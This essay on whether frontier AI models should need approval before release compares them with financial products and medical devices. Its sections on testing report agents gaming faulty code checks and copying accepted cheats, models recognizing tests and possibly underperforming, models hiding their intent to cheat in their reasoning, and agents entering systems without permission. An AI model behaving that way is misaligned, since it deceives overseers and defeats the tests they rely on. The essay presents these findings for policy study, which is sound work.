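The exchanges often failed to predict demand, though they had money at stake. Nearly a quarter of the contracts that the CFTC approved from 1996 through 1998 had not begun trading when its staff counted them. Some may have started trading later, and the exchanges may have shelved others because their plans changed rather than because they had misjudged demand. The house price contracts launched in 2006 attracted little trading.

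It is much more dangerous for an agency to underestimate how large a product will become than to overestimate it, because a contract that nobody trades does no harm.

The American states offer a rare chance to check a reviewer's refusals. Omarova notes that some of them review share offerings on their merits, under what lawyers call blue sky laws. A company that one state refuses can still sell its shares in others, so anyone can compare the returns on refused and approved shares. The refusal of Apple's shares is a single case and cannot show how often the officials were wrong. Even a full comparison of returns would show only whether officials can spot an overpriced share, not whether they can foresee a financial panic.

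### Why volume matters

Suppose a dealer with $50 million of its own money sells credit default swaps on an airline's bonds. Investors who own $30 million of the bonds buy protection for the full amount. If the airline fails and the bonds become worthless, the dealer owes $30 million and pays in full.

Now suppose traders who own no bonds buy another $100 million of protection from the same dealer, under contracts identical to the earlier ones. If the airline fails, the dealer owes $130 million and can pay only about 38 cents on the dollar. The bondholders, who thought they had no risk left, lose more than $18 million. If some of them have borrowed against their protection, their lenders lose money too.

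Posner and Weyl cite Giglio's point that the buyer of a credit default swap takes on a new risk, that the dealer will fail. In the example, that risk is zero until sales pass $50 million, so a trial with the first $30 million would look like a complete success. Total sales also have no natural limit because, as Omarova explains, derivatives let people trade a risk separately from the loan that created it. Traders can bet any number of times on a bank's loan to an airline, even though the bank can lend only so much.

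An official reading the contract in advance would have to forecast, with little help from its text, how many people would sign it, with which dealers, and how much money those dealers would have in a slump.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

AI testers have a large advantage over financial regulators because they can run the product before anyone buys it. But they still need to check whether high test scores predict harm.

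The best check so far concerns biology. Frontier models had begun to beat experts on written tests about viruses and laboratory methods, raising the fear that they could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

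The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks, which together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Three of the tasks formed the core of the process, and 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got genetic sequences wrong, and beginners could not always spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

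A reviewer who had relied on the written tests would probably have overestimated the danger of these models. The specialists and experienced forecasters the team surveyed also overestimated it, expecting 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the others to finish the core tasks.

But the trial does not show that the models were useless to amateurs. So few people finished that the experiment had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. An advantage at the early steps could matter to someone with more than eight weeks.

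The trial was also slow. It ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, longer than the 21 or 45 days of access in Senator Warner's two bills, and the results came out the following February. Two newer models appeared during the trial, and the team gave them to the participants partway through. Developers have long since replaced the models the finding applies to. An agency could run such a trial every year or two to measure how much written tests exaggerate the danger, but it could hardly run one for every model.

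### One success or a thousand

A model that can do something once may not do it every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this by testing 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote the questions in groups of four close variants, starting from ones that at least one of five leading models had answered wrongly in four tries.

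The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant, their average fell to about 86 percent. Weaker models did far worse. Across all 18 models, the gap between a model's best and its consistent performance ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points. Most of the wrong answers involved pictures.

A safety review needs to distinguish between what a model can do at least once and what it does every time. A thief who wants a model to break into a computer can keep trying until it works, so the reviewer should measure the best the model can do in many attempts. A safeguard, however, has to work every time. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times out of 100 and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

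Reviewers can easily miss a rare failure. A safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 attempts without failing. To be 95 percent confident that a safeguard fails less than once in a million attempts, a reviewer would need about three million attempts without a failure. A computer can make that many attempts, which is an advantage over testing a drug or a swap. But the calculation holds only if the attempts resemble what users will try later, and a clever attacker will look for requests that the reviewer did not think of.

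### When tests become too easy

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the model completes half the time. As of March 2026, the method used about 230 tasks, and each model attempted most of them eight times (METR, 2026).

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By then the best models could do nearly all the tasks in METR's collection. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the collection contained few very long tasks, and that METR had guessed how long a person would take on many of those. If a law had required approval for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, nobody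 could have determined whether Claude Opus 4.6 needed approval.

METR has since added longer tasks, on which public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. The full title of its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". This is partly because some important work has no answer that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human experts have to grade such tasks, so a reviewer can't simply run them thousands of times.

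METR's trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than its scores for individual models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's figures while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reliable trend can help Congress judge how soon it needs a law, but an agency approving a particular model would have to rely on that model's less certain score.

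Test scores may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. For tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam reconstructed the benchmark estimates, so the ratios may not be exact. The gap also matters less for misuse than for office work, because criminals, unlike employees, can choose the tasks that a model does well.

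More access does not always settle such questions. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR see internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain. An agency with a legal right to the same evidence might still be unable to tell what it shows.

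### Agents that copy each other

Most tests examine one model working alone, but companies increasingly use agents (models that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision) in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that the same model can behave very differently when it works with other agents.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six frontier models. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty automatic check that correct code could not pass. They could act honestly, by submitting correct code and failing or by reporting the fault, or they could break the instructions and write code designed to fool the check.

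In one experiment, 7 percent of AI agents cheated when they worked alone. Other agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' code. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4 percent cheated. A reviewer who tested the agents only one at a time would have greatly underestimated cheating in teams that saw an accepted cheat.

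Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheat in each. On the first problem, 11 percent of the agents cheated in the next round and 30 percent three rounds later. The figure was 44 percent among agents with at least one cheating neighbor and 2 percent among the rest. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated.

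As with the dealer's swaps, a review of a single unit misses what happens when many units interact. But a tester can run 256 agents in a network before release, which a regulator can't do with banks. Vaid therefore recommends that evaluators let agents see each other's graded work, and an agency could require this.

A review before release would still have to decide which groups and tasks to test, and small changes made a large difference to how often agents cheated. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when Vaid included a sentence stating that the system accepted code that passed the visible checks. Agents in teams whose shared record was still empty cheated in 4 of 68 cases when Vaid left that sentence out. Customers often write such sentences. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rules when they moved on to a second problem.

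The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty check in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a good result on one test of honesty may not carry over to another. Vaid's own experiments all involved programming with one faulty check, and most began with a cheat the experimenter had planted, so they can't show how often models copy cheats in real companies.

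### Models that recognize a test

An AI model may behave differently when it is being examined, whereas the terms of a swap stay the same whether or not an official is reading them. Since 2025, researchers have found that frontier models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks artificial. A model that recognizes a test could behave better than usual, or perform below its true ability on a test of a dangerous skill. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way, using software that detected the test and reduced emissions, though in that case engineers had deliberately designed the software to do so.

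In the example of the 100 models, suppose that half of the harmful models the review would have caught behave well because they recognize the test. The review now catches 2 harmful models and misses 3. The agency should block a flagged model only if H is more than 4.75 times B, twice the earlier figure. Models that pass are three times as likely to be harmful as before. The agency would see only that the review flagged fewer models.

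Testers can look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used another AI system to read the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, though the search found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered questions meant to establish whether the results could be misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

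Reading a model's reasoning helps predict harm only if the reasoning is candid. Vaid cites experiments in which Baker and colleagues tried developers' usual remedy, penalizing a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. Under heavy training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing the intention down. A regulator would therefore want to know whether the developer had trained the model to make its reasoning look good.

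When a model recognizes that it is being tested, some results become less reliable than others. If it breaks into a computer during a test, it can break into computers, whether or not it knew it was being tested. If it fails, it may have lacked the skill or may not have tried. An agency can therefore trust a test that reveals a dangerous ability more than one that finds none, and it can trust a record of good behavior least.

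### A shelved model and nineteen incidents

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what people intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported, according to Reuters, that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

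By October 16, according to Fortune, OpenAI had also published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. It would not be quite fair to count Astra as a success for testing or the 19 cases as failures. Nobody can know what Astra would have done if the public had used it. Most of the 19 cases happened before the company tested Astra, so they can't show that those tests were poor. The total number of tasks the agents had carried out is also unclear, and 19 failures would be far more worrying in 10,000 tasks than in a billion.

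The two best-known cases from July suggest a different limit, because a review at release would have come too late in both. One was the hacking of Hugging Face. In the other, on July 19, agents used their peers' work to get into OpenAI's own research systems without permission. This happened during a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym, according to an OpenAI report linked in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post. Both cases also seem to have involved agents working together, and METR investigated the agents' collaboration and reasoning in the Hugging Face case.

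### Which harms can testers foresee?

Testing predicts harm best when the harm depends mainly on what one model can do and a computer can check the result, as with hacking. A model that finds and exploits a security flaw in real software during a test could do the same for a thief. The tester still has to guess how many thieves there will be and how quickly targets such as hospitals will repair their systems.

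Harm from biological weapons is harder to predict, because a person has to turn the model's advice into something physical. In 2025, written tests were a poor guide to what beginners achieved in practice, and a realistic trial takes months. A reviewer can find out whether a model can provide dangerous information, but has to estimate how much that information would help someone make a weapon.

Tests are least reliable at predicting how a model itself will behave, especially over millions of uses or among other agents. Failures may be too rare to appear in a few hundred attempts, the tester may not think of the conditions that trigger them, and the model may recognize that it is being tested. In judging this behavior, the agency is closer to an official who has to judge a credit default swap from its text.

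Overall, harm is still easier to predict for an AI model than for a financial product. A tester can run the same file that customers will use, as often as time allows, and can repeat the test after the developer changes it. A financial regulator has to rely on surveys and records of similar products. But the regulator's job is simpler in one respect. A swap can do only what its terms provide, so the regulator has to predict only what people will do with it. Reviewers of an AI model have to predict both what people will do with it and what it will do without being told to.

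## What does waiting for approval cost?

Whether an agency should hold back a doubtful product depends partly on what the public would lose if the product were harmless. This is hard to estimate because requiring approval causes three kinds of losses, and usually only the smallest is recorded in anyone's accounts.

The exchange would have to pay lawyers and economists to prepare an application for the hazelnut contract. If the review ran past the harvest, growers would go another year without the contract's protection against a bad October. A second exchange that had been considering a walnut contract might drop the idea because of the expense and the wait.

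The walnut contract is the hardest loss to count, because it leaves no record of an application or a refusal. It could also be the largest, because the hazelnut growers lose one year of protection, while the walnut growers go without it until somebody tries again. But some products that nobody attempts are no loss. Omarova wants approval to discourage banks from inventing needlessly complex products, so a researcher who found many missing products would still have to work out how many would have been worth having.

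To measure how much waiting for approval holds back new products, a researcher needs an approval rule that changes for some products but not for similar ones. If firms then propose many more of the products whose rule changed, and no more of the others, the old rule was probably holding them back. The reason for the change also matters, because if a regulator relaxes a rule just as an industry is about to boom, the old rule will seem to have held back more products than it did.

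### 213 days to launch a fund

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) pools investors' money, often to track a share index, and its own shares trade on an exchange throughout the day. US investment fund law did not provide for ETFs, so from 1992 a firm needed an SEC order exempting it from parts of that law to launch one. The SEC's *Exchange-Traded Funds* (2019), which ended this requirement for most ETFs, contains unusually good figures on the wait for these orders.

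The median order the SEC granted for an ordinary ETF between January 2007 and early April 2019 took 213 days. The fastest tenth took 87 days or less, and the slowest tenth took 669 days or more. A typical application cost about $100,000 in legal fees and other direct expenses. The SEC was granting about 29 orders a year, so it expected the new rule to save applicants $2.9 million a year, which is very little for an industry that managed $3.3 trillion. It estimated that existing funds would spend twice as much, about $5.8 million, on having their staff study the rule.

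The SEC could not estimate what the delay cost in dollars because it had no data on the funds' profits, and the value of being first to market varies too much from case to case. But it concluded that some firms had given up an opportunity because applying would have cost more than they expected to gain, and it thought the process was most likely to discourage small, specialized funds. The 213-day figure covers only successful applications, so it leaves out these firms and any that gave up halfway.

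The requirement fell mainly on newcomers because, since 2000, an order had generally allowed a firm to launch more funds of the same type without applying again. At the end of 2018, 81 firms ran 1,978 ETFs, and the five largest firms ran almost half of them.

### More funds after 2019

Rule 6c-11, which took effect in December 2019, lets a firm launch an ETF without an exemptive order from the SEC if the fund meets standard conditions, such as publishing its holdings. Launches soon increased. *‘ETF Rule’ Playing Out Nicely, So Far*, a 2021 commentary, counted roughly 310 launches so far that year, many of them from small or new firms. InvestmentNews' *Active ETFs dominate US product launches as closures stay in check* cites the research firm Cerulli's count of more than 1,100 launches in 2025, the third record year in a row.

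At the end of 2025, 288 firms offered 4,495 ETFs, according to the industry association ICI. Since 2018, the number of firms had grown about 3.6-fold but the number of funds only about 2.3-fold, as one would expect if the old requirement had mainly kept newcomers out. The comparison is rough because ICI includes some funds that the SEC left out.

The shorter wait cannot explain all of this growth. InvestmentNews' *Peak ETF mania* reports that launches slowed in 2022, when share and bond prices fell. Yet the rule was the same as in 2021, a record year. The rule also improved the product. ThinkAdvisor's *Unpacking the Implications of the SEC's ETF Rule* (2020), written by an investment adviser, explains that the rule gave actively managed funds a tax advantage that index funds already had, and that the adviser's firm changed its business as a result.

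The tax advantage comes from custom baskets, which let a fund choose the securities it exchanges with dealers when it creates or redeems shares. Körükmez's *Microstructure implications of ETF arbitrage with custom baskets* finds that they help corporate bond funds offer easily traded shares in bonds that are hard to trade, but also make the funds follow their indexes less closely. A better test of the effect of waiting would compare firms that already held an order in 2019 with firms that did not. Both groups gained the new freedoms, but only the second avoided having to apply.

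In September 2025 the SEC made a similar change for funds that hold crypto assets directly. Rule 6c-11 did not cover these funds because it applies to funds that invest mainly in securities. Before the change, an exchange needed the SEC's approval to list each fund, which could take up to 240 days. The new generic listing standards let an exchange skip that step if the asset meets certain conditions. For example, an asset qualifies if futures on it have traded for at least six months on a CFTC-regulated exchange. Exchanges can certify those futures themselves, so six months of trading can replace an official's judgment at both agencies.

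### What is a new fund worth?

The number of launches is a poor measure of how much investors gained. A record 146 actively managed ETFs closed in 2025, most with less than $25 million in assets, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Active ETFs Saw Record Launches and Closures in 2025* (2026). Some of these were probably worthwhile experiments, and others may have earned fees for their managers without benefiting anyone else.

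Economists have the same difficulty with financial innovation as a whole, which people have praised as an engine of growth and blamed for the economy's weakness. Lerner and Tufano's *The Consequences of Financial Innovation* proposes using case studies of widely adopted products to explore how history would have gone if nobody had invented or adopted them.

The benefit of a financial product is hard to measure because people would have used something else without it. American ETFs held $13.4 trillion at the end of 2025, but much of that money would otherwise have gone into ordinary index funds. The benefit of ETFs is therefore only what they offer beyond those funds, such as lower taxes and the ability to trade throughout the trading day. Once a product has spread through the whole economy, there is also no unaffected group to compare with. To estimate the cost of a seven-month delay, an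 economist would first have to measure the product's benefit, and then work out how much of it arrived late.

### Contact lenses and ventilator tubing

The best measurement of what approval prevents comes from medical devices, which the FDA sorts into three classes by risk. A maker of a Class III device generally has to submit clinical evidence and get approval. For Class II, it usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and for Class I it generally just registers its factory. In a survey of 204 mostly young firms, FDA-related costs averaged $75 million for the Class III route and $24 million for Class II.

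Sometimes the FDA moves an established type of device to a lower regulatory class. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied 12 types that moved from Class III to Class II, including soft contact lenses, and a larger group that moved from Class II to Class I, such as ventilator tubing. He compared each with device types that had similar records beforehand, types that treated similar ailments, and types that the FDA moved later. Before the change, patents and other measures followed similar trends in the devices that moved and in the comparison groups.

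Rogers left out the cases where manufacturers had petitioned for the move from Class III to Class II. Patent filings in those cases jumped in the year of the announcement, and the long-run effect was more than twice as large, presumably because firms petition when they have something ready to sell. The same bias makes the ETF figures hard to interpret.

After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patents and new devices rose by at least 140 percent, and by more than 300 percent in some comparisons. The new patents drew two to three times as many citations. The percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* gives absolute figures from an earlier version of the study: about 15 more patents a year for each device type, on a base of 8, and 2.3 more devices, on a base of 0.5.

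The number of new devices jumped as soon as the lighter rules took effect. Rogers suggests that firms had already developed some of them or were selling them in Europe. Patents rose gradually over several years, as one would expect if firms had begun research that they would not otherwise have done. So the old rules had probably prevented some inventions as well as delaying others.

Moves from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect. Patents rose by 62 percent, but that could have been chance in the comparison Rogers prefers. Prices of the procedures that use these devices fell by 32 percent, based on an AI model's matching of devices to procedures. With matches made by medical coders, the fall was about 13 percent.

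Daniel Carpenter and others have argued that approval can also help an industry, because customers buy more readily when they trust the product. More firms entered after the FDA relaxed its rules, so this was not the main effect here. But doctors had been using these devices for years and hardly needed the FDA's assurance. A hospital considering its first AI model for diagnosis might value such assurance a good deal.

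### Did the devices become more dangerous?

Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries after devices moved from Class III to Class II, though his preferred comparison shows some sign of more hospitalizations. After devices moved from Class II to Class I, hospitalizations fell by 61 to 71 percent. Deaths seem to have fallen too, but each device type had averaged only about one every five years.

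He attributes much of the improvement to lawsuits. In the 1990s, a firm that had taken a device through Class II review could often cite the review as a defense in court. Once the device moved to Class I, the firm lost that defense and had more reason to prevent injuries. Safety improved most at large firms, which have assets that an injured patient can collect. When the FDA moved another group of devices in 2015, after the courts had already weakened the defense, safety did not change.

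Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II tends to make it safer only if it has been around for at least about 30 years, and that moving one from Class II to Class I tends to do so only after about 63 years. Doctors and engineers are still learning how younger devices fail, and lighter review of them can increase both innovation and danger.

### How far the device study transfers

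The study is good evidence that the expense of proving a product safe can stop firms from trying. Omarova defends her scheme by saying that it would prohibit nothing and only make firms supply information. This understates the burden, because Class III also prohibited nothing, yet supplying the information cost $75 million.

The effect is unlikely to be the same size for frontier models. Small firms make many medical devices, and $24 million is a large sum for them. The firms with the least experience of the FDA also responded most to the lighter rules. A developer that spends over $1 billion a year on research would be unlikely to abandon a model just to save $24 million, but it might abandon one if it expected officials to reject it or could not predict how long their review would take.

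The safety results apply even less to frontier AI. Rogers studied devices that the FDA had picked because their risks were low for their class. ETFs were 27 years old when the SEC relaxed its rule, so they at least resemble a mature device. ChatGPT was four years old in November 2026, and each new model can do things that its predecessors could not. A patient injured by a faulty tube can also sue its maker for compensation, but an AI developer would not have enough money to compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

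Even for devices, the total cost of review remains uncertain. In 2023 Rogers estimated that keeping 2,500 types of device in Class II might forgo up to $55 billion a year in benefits, or $22 million for each type. In the 2025 version, the estimate is about $53 million a year for each type that moves to a lower class. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but they show that estimates depend heavily on the method, even with four decades of data.

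### Estimates for AI

There are few published estimates of what approval would cost in AI. Castro argues against approval largely because of delay and compliance costs, but gives no figure for either. His only number for the length of a review comes from aircraft. Sexton, who favors approval, proposes a budget for CAISI that covers only the reviewers and leaves out the cost of waiting.

If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue of $65 billion a year by a tenth, a 45-day wait would cost the company roughly $800 million in sales. The public could lose more or less than that, because customers usually gain more from a model than they pay for it, but they could use the company's older model or a competitor's during the wait.

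Economists could do better by studying the Fable shutdown of June 2026. They could compare companies that had built Fable into their work with similar companies that used other models. Because hardly anyone expected the shutdown, the comparison would avoid the bias that Rogers found in the petitioned devices. But it would measure only the cost of losing a model suddenly, which is probably higher than the cost of getting one late.

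### A 45-day wait

Another way to judge the cost is by how far a wait would set back what the public can use. Kinniment and colleagues at METR found in November 2026 that the length of the tasks models can complete, most of them in software, doubles about every 3.6 months. If every model has to wait w months before release, the public figure at any date is

2^(−w/3.6)

times what it would have been without the wait. A wait of 45 days is about 1.5 months, so the figure is about 75 percent of what it would have been. The table applies the formula to the 27 hours that the best public models have reached.

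| Wait before release | Public figure on the same date | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 hours | – |
| 21 days | 24 hours | 12% |
| 45 days | 20 hours | 25% |
| 213 days (the median for ETFs) | 7 hours | 74% |
| One year | 2.7 hours | 90% |

These percentages depend on the doubling time, not the 27 hours, and the doubling time is the more reliable of the two. Changing the doubling time by 10 percent in either direction moves the 25 percent only to 23 or 27 percent. But ErnestScribbler points out that the true doubling time could be different if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which nobody outside METR can yet check.

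If a model can handle tasks of up to 20 hours instead of 27, someone who wants help with a one-hour job is unaffected, but someone with a 25-hour job has to wait. A 25 percent shorter limit therefore doesn't necessarily make the model 25 percent less useful.

A fixed wait also does not slow progress. The public would get the 27-hour model and each later model 45 days late, but the delay would not grow, and capability would still double every 3.6 months.

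### When a wait does slow progress

Waiting for approval could slow research more if developers cannot use their own models in the meantime. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate is imprecise, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

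In an extreme case, a developer needs each model to build the next, takes four months to build one, and can do nothing useful while waiting for approval. A 45-day wait before internal use would lengthen each cycle from 4 months to 5.5. The length of tasks its models can handle would then double about every 5 months instead of every 3.6. After one year, the developer's best model would handle tasks about half as long as it would without the wait, and after two years, less than a third as long. In reality, engineers would keep working with older models, so the slowdown would be smaller. But a review before internal use, which ARI and its allies want, could slow development far more than the same review before release. People who think AI is advancing too fast would consider the slowdown a benefit.

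A wait can also slow progress by making research less profitable, though the effect of a short, fixed wait should be modest. If a developer has spent $2 billion on a model and pays 10 percent annual interest on that money, another 45 days costs it about $25 million. As long as its competitors wait equally long, its model still spends just as many months on the market before a better one arrives. Foreign developers that need no approval would shorten that period.

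An unpredictable wait is worse than a predictable one. A firm that applied to launch an ETF could not know whether it would wait less than three months, as a tenth of applicants did, or almost two years, as another tenth did. It had to guess when to rent offices and hire managers, and what date to promise investors. For an AI developer, 669 days would be longer than the useful life of most models, so even a small chance of such a delay could deter investors. A legislature that wants to protect research should worry at least as much about the longest reviews as about the average one.

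### What the time can buy

Waiting also has benefits. Developers can use the time to repair faults, as Anthropic did with Fable's safeguards. Others can meanwhile strengthen their own computer systems, especially if they have access to the new model to find flaws in them.

How long the wait should be depends on how quickly defenders fix security flaws. If hospitals and software companies with early access to a model fix 2 percent of the remaining flaws each day, they will have fixed 35 percent after 21 days, 60 percent after 45 and 84 percent after 90. The second 45 days add only 24 percentage points, while everyone else's losses from the delay keep growing. The 2 percent is an invented figure, and the true rate is probably far lower for old equipment that nobody maintains. If defenders have no access to the model, they may fix almost nothing, and a 45-day wait would leave criminals nearly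 all the same flaws to exploit.

A wait can be worthwhile even if it rarely prevents a disaster. If 45 days cost the public $1 billion, they pay for themselves by removing a 1-in-2,000 chance of a $2 trillion disaster. But if the review finds no fault and hospitals have repaired nothing by the time the model is released, the wait removes none of that chance and still costs $1 billion. The 21 days in Senator Warner's bill are at least meant to be put to use, through a test-bed for critical infrastructure.

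## What counts as a new product, and can sellers avoid review?

A seller that wants to avoid the wait can argue that its product is only a version of one the agency has already approved, or use the product in a way the law does not cover.

Suppose an agency has approved the hazelnut contract, and the exchange then moves the settlement date from October to November. Hardly anyone would want a second review for that. But suppose the exchange also adds a clause that doubles every payment if the price falls by more than 30 cents. The contract would keep its name and customers, but after such a fall, growers who sold it would receive twice what they lost on the crop, so the clause would turn part of their hedge into a bet.

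Omarova thinks coverage may be the hardest part of her scheme to design, and she considers two ways to define it. Congress could require approval only for derivatives, securities backed by pools of loans, and anything else the regulator adds. Or it could require approval for every financial product except simple ones. A savings account whose interest follows a common benchmark rate would then be exempt, but a certificate of deposit whose interest follows a share index would need approval. The second approach is harder to get around because it covers products nobody has thought of yet.

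A bank could not get approval for swaps in general and then sell whatever swaps it liked. If it significantly changed a main feature of an approved product, it would have to decide in writing whether the change altered the risks enough to need a new review. The approval system would therefore include some self-certification, because the seller would make the first judgment. Omarova also suggests that a trading strategy built from several approved products might need separate approval.

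Omarova worries that applications could overwhelm the regulator. The CFTC's load was manageable, as its chair, Brooksley Born, said in December 1997 that exchanges had submitted 15 new contracts since the spring. Banks tailor derivatives to individual clients, so an agency reviewing those would probably receive far more applications. Omarova borrows a partial solution from the European Union's chemicals law, which requires only registration for most low-risk substances made in small amounts and requires approval for dangerous ones. A financial regulator could similarly review only products that a firm expects to sell in large volumes. But if the limit were $100 million, a bank could avoid review by splitting a $120 million deal into four deals of $30 million. The regulator could instead require approval for everything that the most important firms sell, though it is often hard to tell which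 firms are important until one is failing.

### One approved model, four changes

An AI developer can change a product much faster than a bank can. Suppose an agency approves a model that answers programmers' questions, and the developer then improves it four times.

First, the developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a relatively small set of examples. This can change a model's abilities a great deal. When the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said the model had the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). CAISI had found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held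 back the trained parameters for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. An agency that had approved GLM-5.2 would have wanted to review GLM-5.3 too.

But a hospital that fine-tunes a model to write discharge letters in its own style probably won't make the model better at hacking. The agency could have the developer rerun the automatic tests after each change, and let the approval lapse only if a dangerous ability or a safeguard had changed by more than a set amount.

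Next, the developer lets the model browse the web and run programs, without changing its parameters. The approval should stand if the agency tested the model with such tools. But if the agency tested only written answers, it approved something safer than what customers now get. A tool that makes a new kind of harm possible, such as one that controls laboratory equipment, should need its own review.

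The developer then raises the longest job the model may attempt from 20 minutes to 20 hours. This resembles selling more of an approved swap, because the product's text is unchanged but the possible damage has grown. Omarova suggested that firms reapply if sales exceed their estimate, and an AI approval could similarly state the longest running time the agency had tested. Testing long jobs is expensive but need not be slow, because a tester can run 300 20-hour jobs at the same time and finish in a day.

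Finally, the developer sells an agent framework, software that divides a job among many copies of the model. Vaid's experiments are a good reason to review the framework separately, because agents that rarely cheated alone usually copied a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model in isolation materially understates the risk of cyberattack, which depends on the whole system of model, tools, surrounding software and autonomy. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber defense, but it is probably right about this. Omarova's idea about trading strategies also applies, since each part of the system may be harmless alone.

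The simplest approach would be to approve a model for a stated range of tools, running times and numbers of copies, and to require a new review for use outside that range. A developer can enforce those limits on customers if it runs the model on its own computers, but not once it publishes the parameters.

### Counting operations

Most current definitions of a covered model are based on the number of operations used to train it. The FRONTIER Act and California's 2025 law both set the threshold at 10²⁶. California counts later fine-tuning towards the total and requires a new public report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version, a phrase the law does not define. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes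 on a developer's duties for it if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

A threshold like that can miss the changes that matter most. If the original training took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a third of that is about 6.7 × 10²⁵. Someone might remove the model's safeguards with 10²¹ operations, 200,000 times fewer than the original training took. New tools, longer running times and agent frameworks need no further training.

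Senator Warner's July bill and the June executive order define coverage by what a model can do, so they could cover a version like GLM-5.3 even if it had little extra training. One provision of the FRONTIER Act also depends on a change's effects, since an auditor would have to report soon after concluding that a change had undermined the auditor's earlier findings. ARI would require tests of a "model or system" before it reaches the public, and that wording is broad enough to include an agent framework. The drawback of defining coverage by ability is that a developer has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it, though this is a small burden for a company that already runs such tests.

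Developers could also split a large change into smaller ones, as banks could split deals. If approval lapsed whenever a score rose by 10 points, a developer could release five updates that each raised it by 8 points and gain 40 points without a review. The agency can prevent this by comparing each version with the last one it approved instead of the last one released.

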